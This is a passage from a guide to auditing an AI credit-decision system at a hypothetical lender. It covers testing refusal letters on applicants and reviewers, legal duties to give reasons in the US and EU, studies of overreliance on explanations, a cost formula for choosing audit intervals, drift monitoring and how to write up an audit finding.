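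The lender can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to reject any income whose quoted line does not appear on the payslip. The software would also need to recalculate any income that the reader derives from other amounts.

If the reader passes every test after the repair, the auditor can report that, for payslips like these, the quoted line determined the income figure and the names tried had no detectable effect. The figure could still be wrong, since a note can correctly quote an annual bonus that the reader mistook for monthly pay. An untested attribute could also affect the figure, and the supplier's next version could behave differently. The note explains only the income figure, not the decision, so the lender can't use it as the reason in a refusal letter.

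## Testing whether an explanation serves the people who receive it

A refusal letter can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to the applicant. The letter to the applicant with the unreadable payslip accurately described the model's calculation, but it didn't show that the system had assumed an income of $3,150. The auditor has to test explanations on people to find failures like this.

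### Three recipients with different needs

In *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI*, Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025) match each audience for an explanation with a purpose, and they consider faithfulness essential for every audience. Someone subject to a decision wants to know how to change it, so the explanation should be easy for a layperson to follow and suggest an action. An organisation that uses a model wants to check the output against its own expertise, which requires stable explanations that an expert can compare with existing knowledge.

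This scheme misses something applicants need. The refused applicant with the unreadable payslip had nothing to change, because the mistake was the lender's. The auditor can set out the needs at the lender like this:

| Recipient | What they must be able to do | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Say what counted against them, spot a wrong entry, name a change that would help | The main reasons, with the figures the lender used |
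| Reviewing employee | Reject a wrong output and leave a correct one alone | Each figure beside the document it came from |
| Regulator | Reconstruct the decision and check the stated reasons against it | Inputs, versions and the full calculation |

The regulator's needs are the easiest to test. The auditor gives 20 case files to an analyst who has never worked with the system and checks whether the analyst can reproduce the estimates and reasons without the lender's help. Most applicants would find the same files overwhelming.

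### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, Regulation B requires a creditor to tell applicants of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The creditor must either give the reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough.

The CFPB published two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. In the first, from 2022, it stated that a creditor can't use the excuse that its algorithm is too complex to explain. In the second, from 2023, it restated the rule against ticking the nearest reason on a checklist. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the duty itself, which is in the regulation.

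CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) then changed the rules on discrimination, on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, but not the section on refusal notices. Under one revised comment, a creditor who turns someone down for a special credit programme must still send the usual notice. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026.

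Under the amended rule, a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group no longer breaches the Act unless the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. An auditor who finds a gap between groups may therefore have to base the finding on another law or on the lender's own promises. A lender that gives a false reason in a letter still breaches Regulation B.

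### What Europeans can ask for

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The woman asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to receive about such decisions.

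The explanation she received was easy to understand but apparently false. According to the CJEU judgment, the Austrian court that referred the case noted that the information showed her to have very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. That court's expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

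According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling thus allows for a readable explanation for the customer and a fuller record for officials to check.

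EU consumers also have the right to ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and its logic. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives the directive's application date as 20 November 2026. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the directive's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's that one can be used to interpret the other, though not everyone accepts this.

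The third right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, covers decisions that an operator bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it may add little for borrowers.

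The start date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The 2026 amendment did not change the article, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* still shows 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, so the right formally exists already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that nobody can use Article 86 against a lender before then. A claimant could argue otherwise, since Steptoe notes that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address.

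The European Union amendment exempts older systems, so even after that date, a lender that keeps its present system unchanged might not owe borrowers an explanation under Article 86 in 2028. It would still owe them one under the other two laws.

None of these rules sets a pass mark for whether people understand the explanations they receive, so the auditor has to supply the test. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business Manual* (2025) notes that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on how companies should comply.

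### Can applicants use the letter?

Suppose the auditor recruits 400 people who have applied for credit in the past year and randomly splits them into two equal groups. One group gets the lender's current letter, which names two factors. The other gets a revised letter that adds the figures behind them, such as "We used a monthly income of $3,150 and monthly debt payments of $945."

Each person imagines being the applicant and works through two cases, each with payslips, a list of debts and the refusal letter. The lender has used the wrong income in one case, while everything is correct in the other. The cases come in random order, and nobody knows in advance that one contains an error. The auditor asks what counted against the applicant, whether any of the lender's information looks wrong, and what the applicant could change to get approved. To mark the last answer, the auditor enters the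 proposed change into a copy of the risk model and checks whether the estimate falls below 10%.

A letter meets the criterion if at least 75% of applicants can do each task. This threshold is a judgement, and it means that as many as 7,500 of the 30,000 people refused each year might be unable to do a given task. To be 95% confident that a letter meets the criterion for a task, the auditor needs 161 of the 200 test readers to succeed. If 85% of applicants can do the task, the letter would pass about 97% of the time. With only 50 readers, the pass mark would be 43, and the same letter would fail about half the time.

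The correct case guards against people who report an error in everything. The auditor allows no more than 20 false alarms among the 200 readers of each letter. The results might look like this:

| Task | Current letter | Revised letter | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what counted against the applicant | 172 | 178 | 161 |
| Finds the wrong income | 22 | 168 | 161 |
| Names a change that leads to approval | 54 | 131 | 161 |
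| Reports an error where there is none | 18 | 12 | 20 or fewer |

Readers of the current letter can repeat its reasons but can't do much with them. Adding two figures to the letter solves most of the problem of wrong entries. The figures would also have helped the lender, because some of the 2,000 applicants with a default income would have written in to say they earned more than $3,150.

The revised letter still fails on the third task, because people know that their debts are too high but not how much lower the debts would have to be. A third version could add a counterfactual, for example that debt payments of $400 a month would have led to approval. The auditor needs to test this version on new readers, with a harder question that they can't answer by copying a sentence from the letter. Asking whether payments of $600 would have been low enough shows whether they have understood the counterfactual.

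Paid volunteers may read more carefully than people who have just been refused a loan, or less carefully because they have nothing at stake. The auditor can repeat the test by phone with 50 people the lender has recently refused, using their own letters. If these applicants do much worse than the volunteers, the volunteers' results are too optimistic.

### Is the change possible?

An applicant may be unable to make a change that would alter the model's decision. Someone who has been in a job for eight months can wait until they reach a year, but they can't lengthen a short credit history much by next month or lower their age. Paying off debts may require the money they wanted to borrow.

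For each of the 400 letters in the earlier sample, the auditor checks whether the applicant could change the named factors enough within a year, judging by the income and debts in the file, and whether the lender would then approve the loan. The auditor needs to run the second check on the whole system, including all its rules. Otherwise, the auditor could pass advice like that in Arunkumar V's housing example, which would have led to a second refusal. The auditor also has to change related figures together. For example, paying off a loan from savings reduces both the applicant's debts and their bank balance.

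Suppose 140 of the 400 letters pass on both counts. The other 260 don't necessarily break any rule, since Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, not to explain how to get approved. Some applicants can't realistically change anything that would get them approved, and the lender would do better to tell them so than to suggest an impossible change. If a realistic change exists and the letter omits it, the auditor can record a finding that the letter falls short of the lender's own promise to give useful reasons.

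The auditor can check this using later applications, by finding people who made the change and applied again, and counting how many the lender approved. Old advice may no longer hold if the lender has since replaced the risk model, so a lender that states a change in its letter should also state how long it will honour that advice.

### Letters that arrive too late

An applicant who finds a wrong entry can use it to appeal only if there is still time. Suppose the lender accepts appeals for 30 days after the decision, and the criterion is that at least 95% of applicants have at least 14 days left when the letter arrives. The auditor compares the decision log with delivery records and finds that 27,600 of the 30,000 applicants (92%) have that long. The lender fails the criterion, and 2,400 applicants a year have less than 14 days to appeal. Counting the 30 days from delivery instead of from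 the decision would fix this at almost no cost.

An auditor can next check whether appeals that cite the letter succeed more often than others. Suppose 300 of the lender's 900 appeals dispute something in the letter and 150 of them succeed, while 120 of the other 600 succeed. The difference between 50% and 20% doesn't prove that the letter helps, because people who can point to a wrong figure probably had a stronger case to begin with.

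A trial would distinguish between the two explanations. For a few months, the lender sends the current letter to 5,000 refused applicants and the revised letter to another 5,000, chosen at random. If the first group wins 45 appeals and the second wins 75, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the revised letter has helped about 30 more people overturn a refusal. The auditor should count wins per letter sent. The share of appeals that succeed could fall even if the revised letter is better, because clearer letters may also encourage people with weak cases to appeal. Staff who don't know which letter an applicant received should decide the appeals.

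### Do explanations help employees catch mistakes?

Experiments have often found that explanations make people agree with a model more, whether or not the model is right. This happens even though an explanation, such as one on a credit officer's screen, is supposed to help the person notice when the model is wrong.

In several experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Only some of them could see how the model worked. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

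Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar test on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure, and were right 73% of the time without AI. They then used AI models, some of which were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The explanations were overlays showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed.

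| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did far more harm than the explanations undid, and the 2-point improvement could be due to chance. A hospital could not have relied on the explanations to protect patients from a faulty model.

Language models raise the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

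Explanations can reduce misplaced trust under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. This may also be why sources helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, since people can check a source. For the same reason, a note that points to a line on a payslip should help a credit officer more than a paragraph about why the applicant seems risky, which gives the officer nothing to compare with the file.

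These experiments used other tasks and mostly people with no training in credit, so the auditor has to test the lender's own staff.

### A test for the lender's reviewers

Suppose 20 credit officers each review 60 past applications for which a panel has already settled the right decision. The system's recommendation is wrong in 20 of the 60. Each officer sees half the applications with an explanation and half without, and has the normal amount of time. Together they make 1,200 decisions.

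| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 340 of 400 (85%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 90 of 200 (45%) | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Right decision overall | 430 of 600 (72%) | 436 of 600 (73%) |

When given explanations, the officers agreed with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they caught fewer of the mistakes they are there to catch. The overall figures do not show this harm.

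Overall accuracy is even more misleading in daily work, where wrong recommendations are rarer. If 5% are wrong, the officers would be right

0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 45% = 83%

of the time without explanations, and 90% with them. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would score 95%. The auditor should therefore set a separate pass mark for each of the first two rows, for example that explanations must not lower the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject.

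Decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another, so 1,200 decisions carry less information than 1,200 independent ones would. Comparing each officer's performance with and without explanations helps with this. If 16 of the 20 officers caught fewer mistakes when they had explanations, the effect is probably real. If three officers account for most of the difference, they may need training, and the screen may be fine.

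The auditor can add a third version of the screen that replaces the reasons with the payslip, opened at the line the income figure came from. If officers catch more mistakes with this version, the lender should use it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This test gives direct evidence of whether the lender's officers can do so.

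### Reporting truth and usefulness separately

The most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself, but that is useless to almost everyone the model affects. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The woman in that case had instead received a readable explanation that didn't match how she was treated.

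Some scoring schemes average faithfulness with ease of understanding. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) rates explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Language models get 2 for faithfulness, because their written steps don't reveal their actual reasoning, and 5 for being easy to understand. With the other three criteria included, their overall score is 3, which doesn't show whether the operator should make the explanations more faithful or easier to understand.

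The auditor can use one table to report the faithfulness of the lender's 400 letters, measured by the comprehensiveness test, and their usefulness, measured by the test of possible changes.

| | Applicant could act on it | Applicant could not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right factors | 130 | 222 | 352 |
| Names the wrong factors | 10 | 38 | 48 |

Only 130 letters, about a third, are both true and useful in this sense. The 222 need more information, such as the figures used or a statement that no quick change would help. The 48 need different reasons. The lender should correct these before it makes any letter easier to read, because a clearer letter with the wrong reasons would persuade more people to spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

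## Deciding how often to audit

Each of these results describes the lender's system at the time of the test. The supplier could change the document reader a week later, or a recession could change who repays. The auditor and the lender therefore have to decide when to test again. An audit can be scheduled at regular intervals, triggered by an event, or based on continuous monitoring.

### Dates, triggers and monitoring

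An audit on a fixed date is easy to plan and enforce, but a fault that begins the day after a yearly audit can run for a year. The operator also knows when the auditor is coming. An auditor who looked only at the lender's current settings in mid-February would see a threshold of 10% and miss the drop to 9% at the end of a quarter. Each audit should therefore cover the logs and configuration history for the whole period since the last one.

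A trigger is an event that starts an audit before its scheduled date, such as a model update or a rise in appeals. Triggers work well for changes the lender makes itself. After one update, a server kept running the old model for six days. A replay on every server straight after the update would have exposed this on the first day. But a trigger only works if somebody notices the event. The missing-income fault began without any change at the lender, when an employer redesigned its payslips.

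Continuous monitoring can catch a sudden change within hours, but only if the operator measures what changed and someone receives the warning. The lender's diagram showed an alert for reader failures, but its system had none.

It makes sense to combine the three. Monitoring supplies many of the triggers, and audits on fixed dates look for problems nobody noticed. The remaining decision is how far apart the fixed dates should be.

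### The interval that costs least

Frequent audits cost more, but they leave faults less time to do harm. Let T be the interval between audits in years, c the cost of one audit, r the number of new faults per year, and L the harm that an undetected fault does in a year. Audits then cost c/T a year. Faults begin at random times, so on average a fault has been running for half an interval when the next audit finds it, and has done harm of LT/2. The total cost per year is

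c/T + rLT/2.

This is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−c/T² + rL/2 = 0, so T = √(2c ÷ (rL)).

Suppose a complete audit of the lender costs $60,000, and two faults as serious as the missing incomes began in the past four years, so r is 0.5. A typical fault wrongly refuses 240 people a year. Each refusal costs the lender $500 in lost profit and the applicant $1,500 in more expensive borrowing, so L is 240 × $2,000 = $480,000. The best interval is

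√(2 × 60,000 ÷ (0.5 × 480,000)) = √0.5 = 0.71 years, or 8.5 months.

If a fault did ten times as much harm, the interval would fall to 2.7 months. It shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, because each extra audit also costs money.

| Interval | Audits per year | Undetected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $240,000 | $30,000 | $270,000 |
| 6 months | $120,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
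| 8.5 months | $85,000 | $85,000 | $170,000 |
| 12 months | $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| 24 months | $30,000 | $240,000 | $270,000 |

The total hardly changes between six months and a year, so the lender needs only roughly correct figures to choose a reasonable interval. But two faults in four years are weak evidence of the fault rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.8 faults a year, which would put the best interval anywhere from two years down to four and a half months.

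### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that an audit finds every fault. This is optimistic. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If each audit has a probability q of finding a given fault, the fault survives for an average of

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2).

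When q is one half, this is 1.5T, three times as long as before. The best interval is then shorter by a factor of √3, falling from 8.5 months to 4.9 months.

That result depends on each audit having a fresh chance of finding the fault. If the auditor has no test for half of the faults, repeating the audit won't reveal them. Only the other half affect the timing, so r falls to 0.25 and the best interval rises to 12 months. The lender should then spend the money it saves on new tests. An auditor can find out which situation applies by planting a few known faults in a copy of the system and seeing which ones a second team finds.

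Another assumption is that faults arrive at a steady rate and do steady harm. A new system probably has more faults in its first months, so the first few audits should be closer together. The harm from a fault may also grow, for example as more employers adopt the payslip design that the reader can't read.

The formula also leaves out other ways of finding faults. If monitoring and triggers caught three-quarters of faults immediately, r would fall to 0.125 and the interval would double to 17 months. Before auditing less often, the lender should have to show that they caught that share of past faults. The formula leaves out repair time too. Slow repairs add to the harm, but they don't change the best interval if they take equally long whenever the audit happens.

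### Should anyone put a price on the harm?

Some people will object to treating a wrongful refusal as only a cost to weigh against an auditor's fee. The formula adds up gains and losses across different people, and an applicant who pays $1,500 more for a loan gets nothing from the lender's savings on audits. Some harms, such as unlawful discrimination, are also wrong however little money is lost.

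One reply is that any audit interval implies a dollar value for the harm a fault does, even if nobody states it. Rearranging the formula gives that yearly harm as L = 2c ÷ (rT²). A lender that audits every two years is acting as if a fault did $60,000 of harm a year, or $250 per wrongful refusal, which is less than the profit the lender itself loses. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it.

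If the lender counts only its own losses, at $500 per refusal, L is $120,000 and the best interval is 17 months, twice as long as when applicants' losses are also counted. The lender pays for the audits while applicants bear most of the harm, which is a good argument for not letting the lender alone set the interval.

These replies don't fully answer the objection, because a low average can still include serious harm to a few people. The auditor can add a limit on the number of people harmed, for example that no fault of the typical size should wrongly refuse more than 100 people before an audit. At 240 wrongful refusals a year, this means an audit every five months, and the lender should use this interval or the formula's, whichever is shorter. The formula only helps decide when to look for faults and doesn't justify leaving a known one in place.

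### How many cases it takes to notice a change

An audit can also come too soon, before there are enough new cases to show a change. Suppose the lender's decisions have an established error rate of 4%, judged by officers' blind re-decisions. The auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a rise from p₀ to p₁, the number of cases needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]².

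If the officers can check 40 applications a week, the waiting times are:

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Cases needed | Time at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,560 | 64 weeks |
| 6% | 680 | 17 weeks |
| 8% | 190 | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 92 | just over 2 weeks |

An auditor who checks 680 cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6% would expect about 27 errors if the rate had not changed and 41 if it had risen, and would raise the alarm at 36. A monthly audit of 160 cases would usually miss such a rise. If the 4% is only an estimate from an earlier sample, the auditor needs about 1,470 cases in each of the two samples. The zero-error samples used earlier can be used to rule out a given error rate, but not to detect a change.

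The auditor can often finish sooner with a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The auditor keeps a running total, adding ln(0.06/0.04) = 0.405 for each error and subtracting ln(0.96/0.94) = 0.021 for each correct decision. The auditor stops and reports a rise if the total reaches 2.77, or stops and reports no rise if it falls to −1.56. The test takes about 420 cases on average when the error rate has risen to 6%, and about 340 when it is still 4%. The auditor has to fix both limits in advance, as with a sample size.

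Collecting enough data on small groups takes much longer. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a rule on auditing automated hiring tools, includes an example with 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of them, or 41.2%. Their "impact ratio" is 0.789, which is this rate divided by the rate for white men, the group selected most often. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, provided the published summary gives the reason and the group's numbers. Pooling several years would give a steadier figure, but it would mix results from different versions of the tool.

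Repayment outcomes also take a year or more to appear, however many loans the lender makes, so the auditor can't repeat the calibration test on new loans every quarter. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, but many borrowers who eventually default make their first few payments.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes past results a poor guide to current ones. The applicants may change, or the same kind of applicant may start to behave differently. In a recession, people with unchanged incomes and debts may default more often, which auditors can detect only from outcomes.

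Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index. The auditor sorts an input into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band at an earlier date (e) with the current share (a):

index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e).

Here is an example for time in current job:

| Time in job | Last year | This quarter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
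| 1 to 5 years | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Over 5 years | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |

The index is 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. This value falls between the two, so the lender should find out why it has more applicants in new jobs. But the rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed.

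The index would also have failed to detect the missing incomes. Suppose ten income bands each held 10% of applicants, and the script moved 2% of all applicants into the band containing $3,150. That band would grow to 11.8%, the others would shrink to 9.8%, and the index would be 0.003. A count of how often each exact income appears would have revealed the fault at once, so the lender should monitor that too.

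### Triggers with thresholds

A trigger needs a threshold, or the lender will argue each time about whether the event was serious enough. These would suit the lender:

| Trigger | Threshold | What to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt change | Any new risk model, or any other change that alters more than 1% of decisions in a replay of 1,000 stored cases | The changed part, then decisions and letters |
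| Supplier update | The supplier announces one, or at least 9 of the 200 weekly test documents give a different income | The document reader |
| New population | The lender plans to accept a new group of applicants, or an existing group's share doubles | Decisions about that group |
| Drift | Index above 0.25 for any input, or 36 errors in 680 checked cases | Decisions |
| Appeals | At least 37 successful appeals in a month | The cases behind the appeals, and the letters |
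| Incident | One fault that changed ten or more decisions, or one letter with no log entry | The path those cases took |

The threshold of nine documents allows for the reader's normal variation. When the auditor submitted the same 400 payslips twice, six incomes changed, so about three changes in 200 are normal. Chance alone would produce nine or more changes about once in five years of weekly tests. A threshold of five would raise a false alarm every five or six weeks, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

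The appeals threshold needs a new baseline whenever the lender changes its letters. Applicants currently win 270 appeals a year, or 22 to 23 a month, so 37 in one month would be well outside the normal range. But in the trial of the revised letter, applicants won 75 appeals per 5,000 letters. If the lender sent that letter to everyone, applicants would win about 37 appeals a month, and the trigger would go off roughly every second month because the letter was helping more of them appeal successfully.

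A trigger should start an audit of only the affected part. If every supplier update led to a complete audit costing $60,000, the lender's staff would have a reason to describe updates as minor.

### Intervals that rules require

Few existing rules set a number. These were the positions in December 2026:

| Rule | Who it covers | Required timing |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Employers and employment agencies that screen people with automated tools | A bias audit no more than one year before use |
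| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | An independent audit at least once a year |
| EU AI Act, audits by notified bodies | Some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products, from December 2027 or August 2028 | "Periodic" audits, with no interval |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | Normally a surveillance audit every year and recertification every three years |
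| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employers that use AI in employment decisions | No audit interval |

New York City's rule is simple to check, and the city DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still gives the one-year limit. But the rule's section on bias audits doesn't separately require a new audit when the tool changes, and the minimum calculations cover only how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. An employer could meet the deadline without anyone checking whether the tool picks good candidates. The deadline also needs enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

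According to EUR-Lex, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to pay for their own yearly audits. These audits examine how a platform complies with the Act, including how it manages risks such as the spread of illegal content, and they don't apply to lenders.

The AI Act relies more on events that trigger a new assessment. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess whether products meet EU rules. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it must periodically audit a provider's quality management system and may run further tests on the AI systems it has certified. The provider must tell it about any change that could affect a certified system's compliance, and the notified body then decides whether a new assessment is necessary. The European Union's *Article 44* also limits certificates to four years for stand-alone high-risk systems and five for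 AI in regulated products, and they can be renewed after a reassessment. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the periodic audits also apply to high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices when a notified body assesses them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, assess their own compliance without a notified body, so these rules will not give the lender an outside auditor.

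Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 requires an external audit every year, but surveillance audits cover only part of the management system. The standard also requires internal audits "at planned intervals", which the organisation chooses.

American state laws vary. Illinois's amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require employers to notify people about the use of AI in employment decisions and ban discriminatory use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer may need audits to show that it complies with the ban, but has to decide when to do them. A bill in the New York State Senate would go further by requiring employers with 100 or more staff to have an impartial impact assessment no more than a year before they use a tool.

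The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs automated decisions by federal institutions, provides for a review of the directive itself every two years. This is sometimes misread as a two-year audit cycle for each system. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) confirms that the period applies to the directive, listing the longer interval among changes to how the government reviews its own policy. The next review led to amendments in June 2025 that strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

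### The new American guidance for banks

For 15 years, American banks timed their model checks by SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It told banks to review each model at least once a year, to see whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation (the bank's own check that the model performs as expected) was sufficient. The yearly review did not have to be a full validation, but some banks treated it as one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agency had previously clarified to community banks that its guidance did not require validation every year.

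On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no interval. The timing of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, data limits, and other practical constraints. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has been validated, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. How often a bank reports on monitoring depends on the type of model, the availability of new data, and the model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with its importance to the bank's decisions.

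These factors resemble the terms in the interval formula. Frequent changes raise r, greater importance raises L, and scarce data limits how short the interval can be. The guidance doesn't quantify these factors, however, and following it is optional. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks revisit policies built around fixed validation cycles. It also notes that the guidance is now aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion.

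The larger gap for an auditor is in what SR 26-2 counts as a model. It excludes generative and agentic AI, along with simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its risk model but not its document reader, its threshold, or the script that filled in $3,150. Banks are supposed to control such tools through their general risk management, and the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until the agencies say more, a bank could follow the guidance fully without examining the part of the system that did the most harm here.

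Dropping the yearly rule is defensible, since a model that changes every month needs auditing more often than one that hasn't changed in years. But without a default, nobody has to explain a long interval between audits. An auditor can partly make up for this by asking the lender to write down the interval for each part of its system and the estimates of cost, fault rate and harm used to choose it.

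### A year at the lender

The lender can time each kind of audit separately. Suppose the $60,000 and the 0.5 faults a year divide as follows, with the same yearly harm of $480,000 from each undetected fault:

| | Cost of one audit | New faults per year | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | $20,000 | 0.25 | 6.9 months |
| Decisions | $30,000 | 0.125 | 12 months |
| Explanations | $10,000 | 0.125 | 6.9 months |

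After rounding, the schedule is two audits of architecture, one of decisions and two of explanations each year, for $90,000. With undetected harm included, the total is $165,000 a year, compared with $170,000 for complete audits every 8.5 months, and the cost of arranging extra visits could cancel this small saving. The main advantage of separate timing is that each audit can take place when its evidence is ready.

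| When | Architecture | Decisions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Full audit, including the December quarter-end | | |
| March | | Full audit, with loans that have at least a year of repayments | |
| April | | | Test 400 letters and 400 of the document reader's notes |
| June to August | Full audit on an unannounced date | | |
| October | | | Test 400 letters and 400 notes again |
| All year | Compare the files on every server and submit the 200 test documents weekly | Re-decide 40 random applications a week, and calculate drift and count appeals monthly | Test any new letter on applicants before using it |

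The architecture audit comes first because the auditor needs to know which system is running before testing its decisions. The audit of the letters comes after the audit of the decisions because the lender may change its risk model or threshold in response to the March audit, and would then need to test its reasons again. If that change takes until June, the April test should wait until then. The auditor, not the lender, should choose the 40 applications each week.

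The lender also needs a reserve for triggered audits, and it should not cancel a scheduled audit just because it recently ran a triggered one. For example, a check of the document reader in May does not replace a check of the threshold in July.

At the end of the year, the lender updates its estimates. If another three serious faults began during the year, the total is five in five years, r rises to one, and the best interval for a complete audit falls from 8.5 months to six.

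## Reporting findings and seeing them fixed

Audits are useful only if the lender acts on the results. The auditor writes up each fault separately, in enough detail for the lender to fix it and for an outsider to check the fix.

### Writing a finding

A finding needs seven parts. Here is the one about missing incomes:

| Part | Finding: the system invents incomes |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The system decides no application on an income that didn't come from the applicant's documents |
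| Evidence | The system decided test applications with unreadable payslips within seconds. The log shows an income of exactly $3,150 in 2,040 cases, when about 40 would be normal. Two people read 200 of the payslips |
| Gap | About 2,000 of 100,000 decisions used an invented income |
| Cause | A script replaces blank incomes with $3,150. Nobody is responsible for the script, and nobody connected the alert for reader failures |
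| People affected | About 260 applicants a year get the wrong result (likely range 170 to 350). About 240 of them are wrongly refused |
| Remedy | No automatic decision without an income from the documents, a working alert, and a new decision for everyone affected |
| Deadline | One day to stop the automatic decisions, 30 days for the alert, 60 days for past cases. The head of credit is responsible |

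The figure of 240 comes from the sample, in which 24 of the 26 wrong results were refusals.

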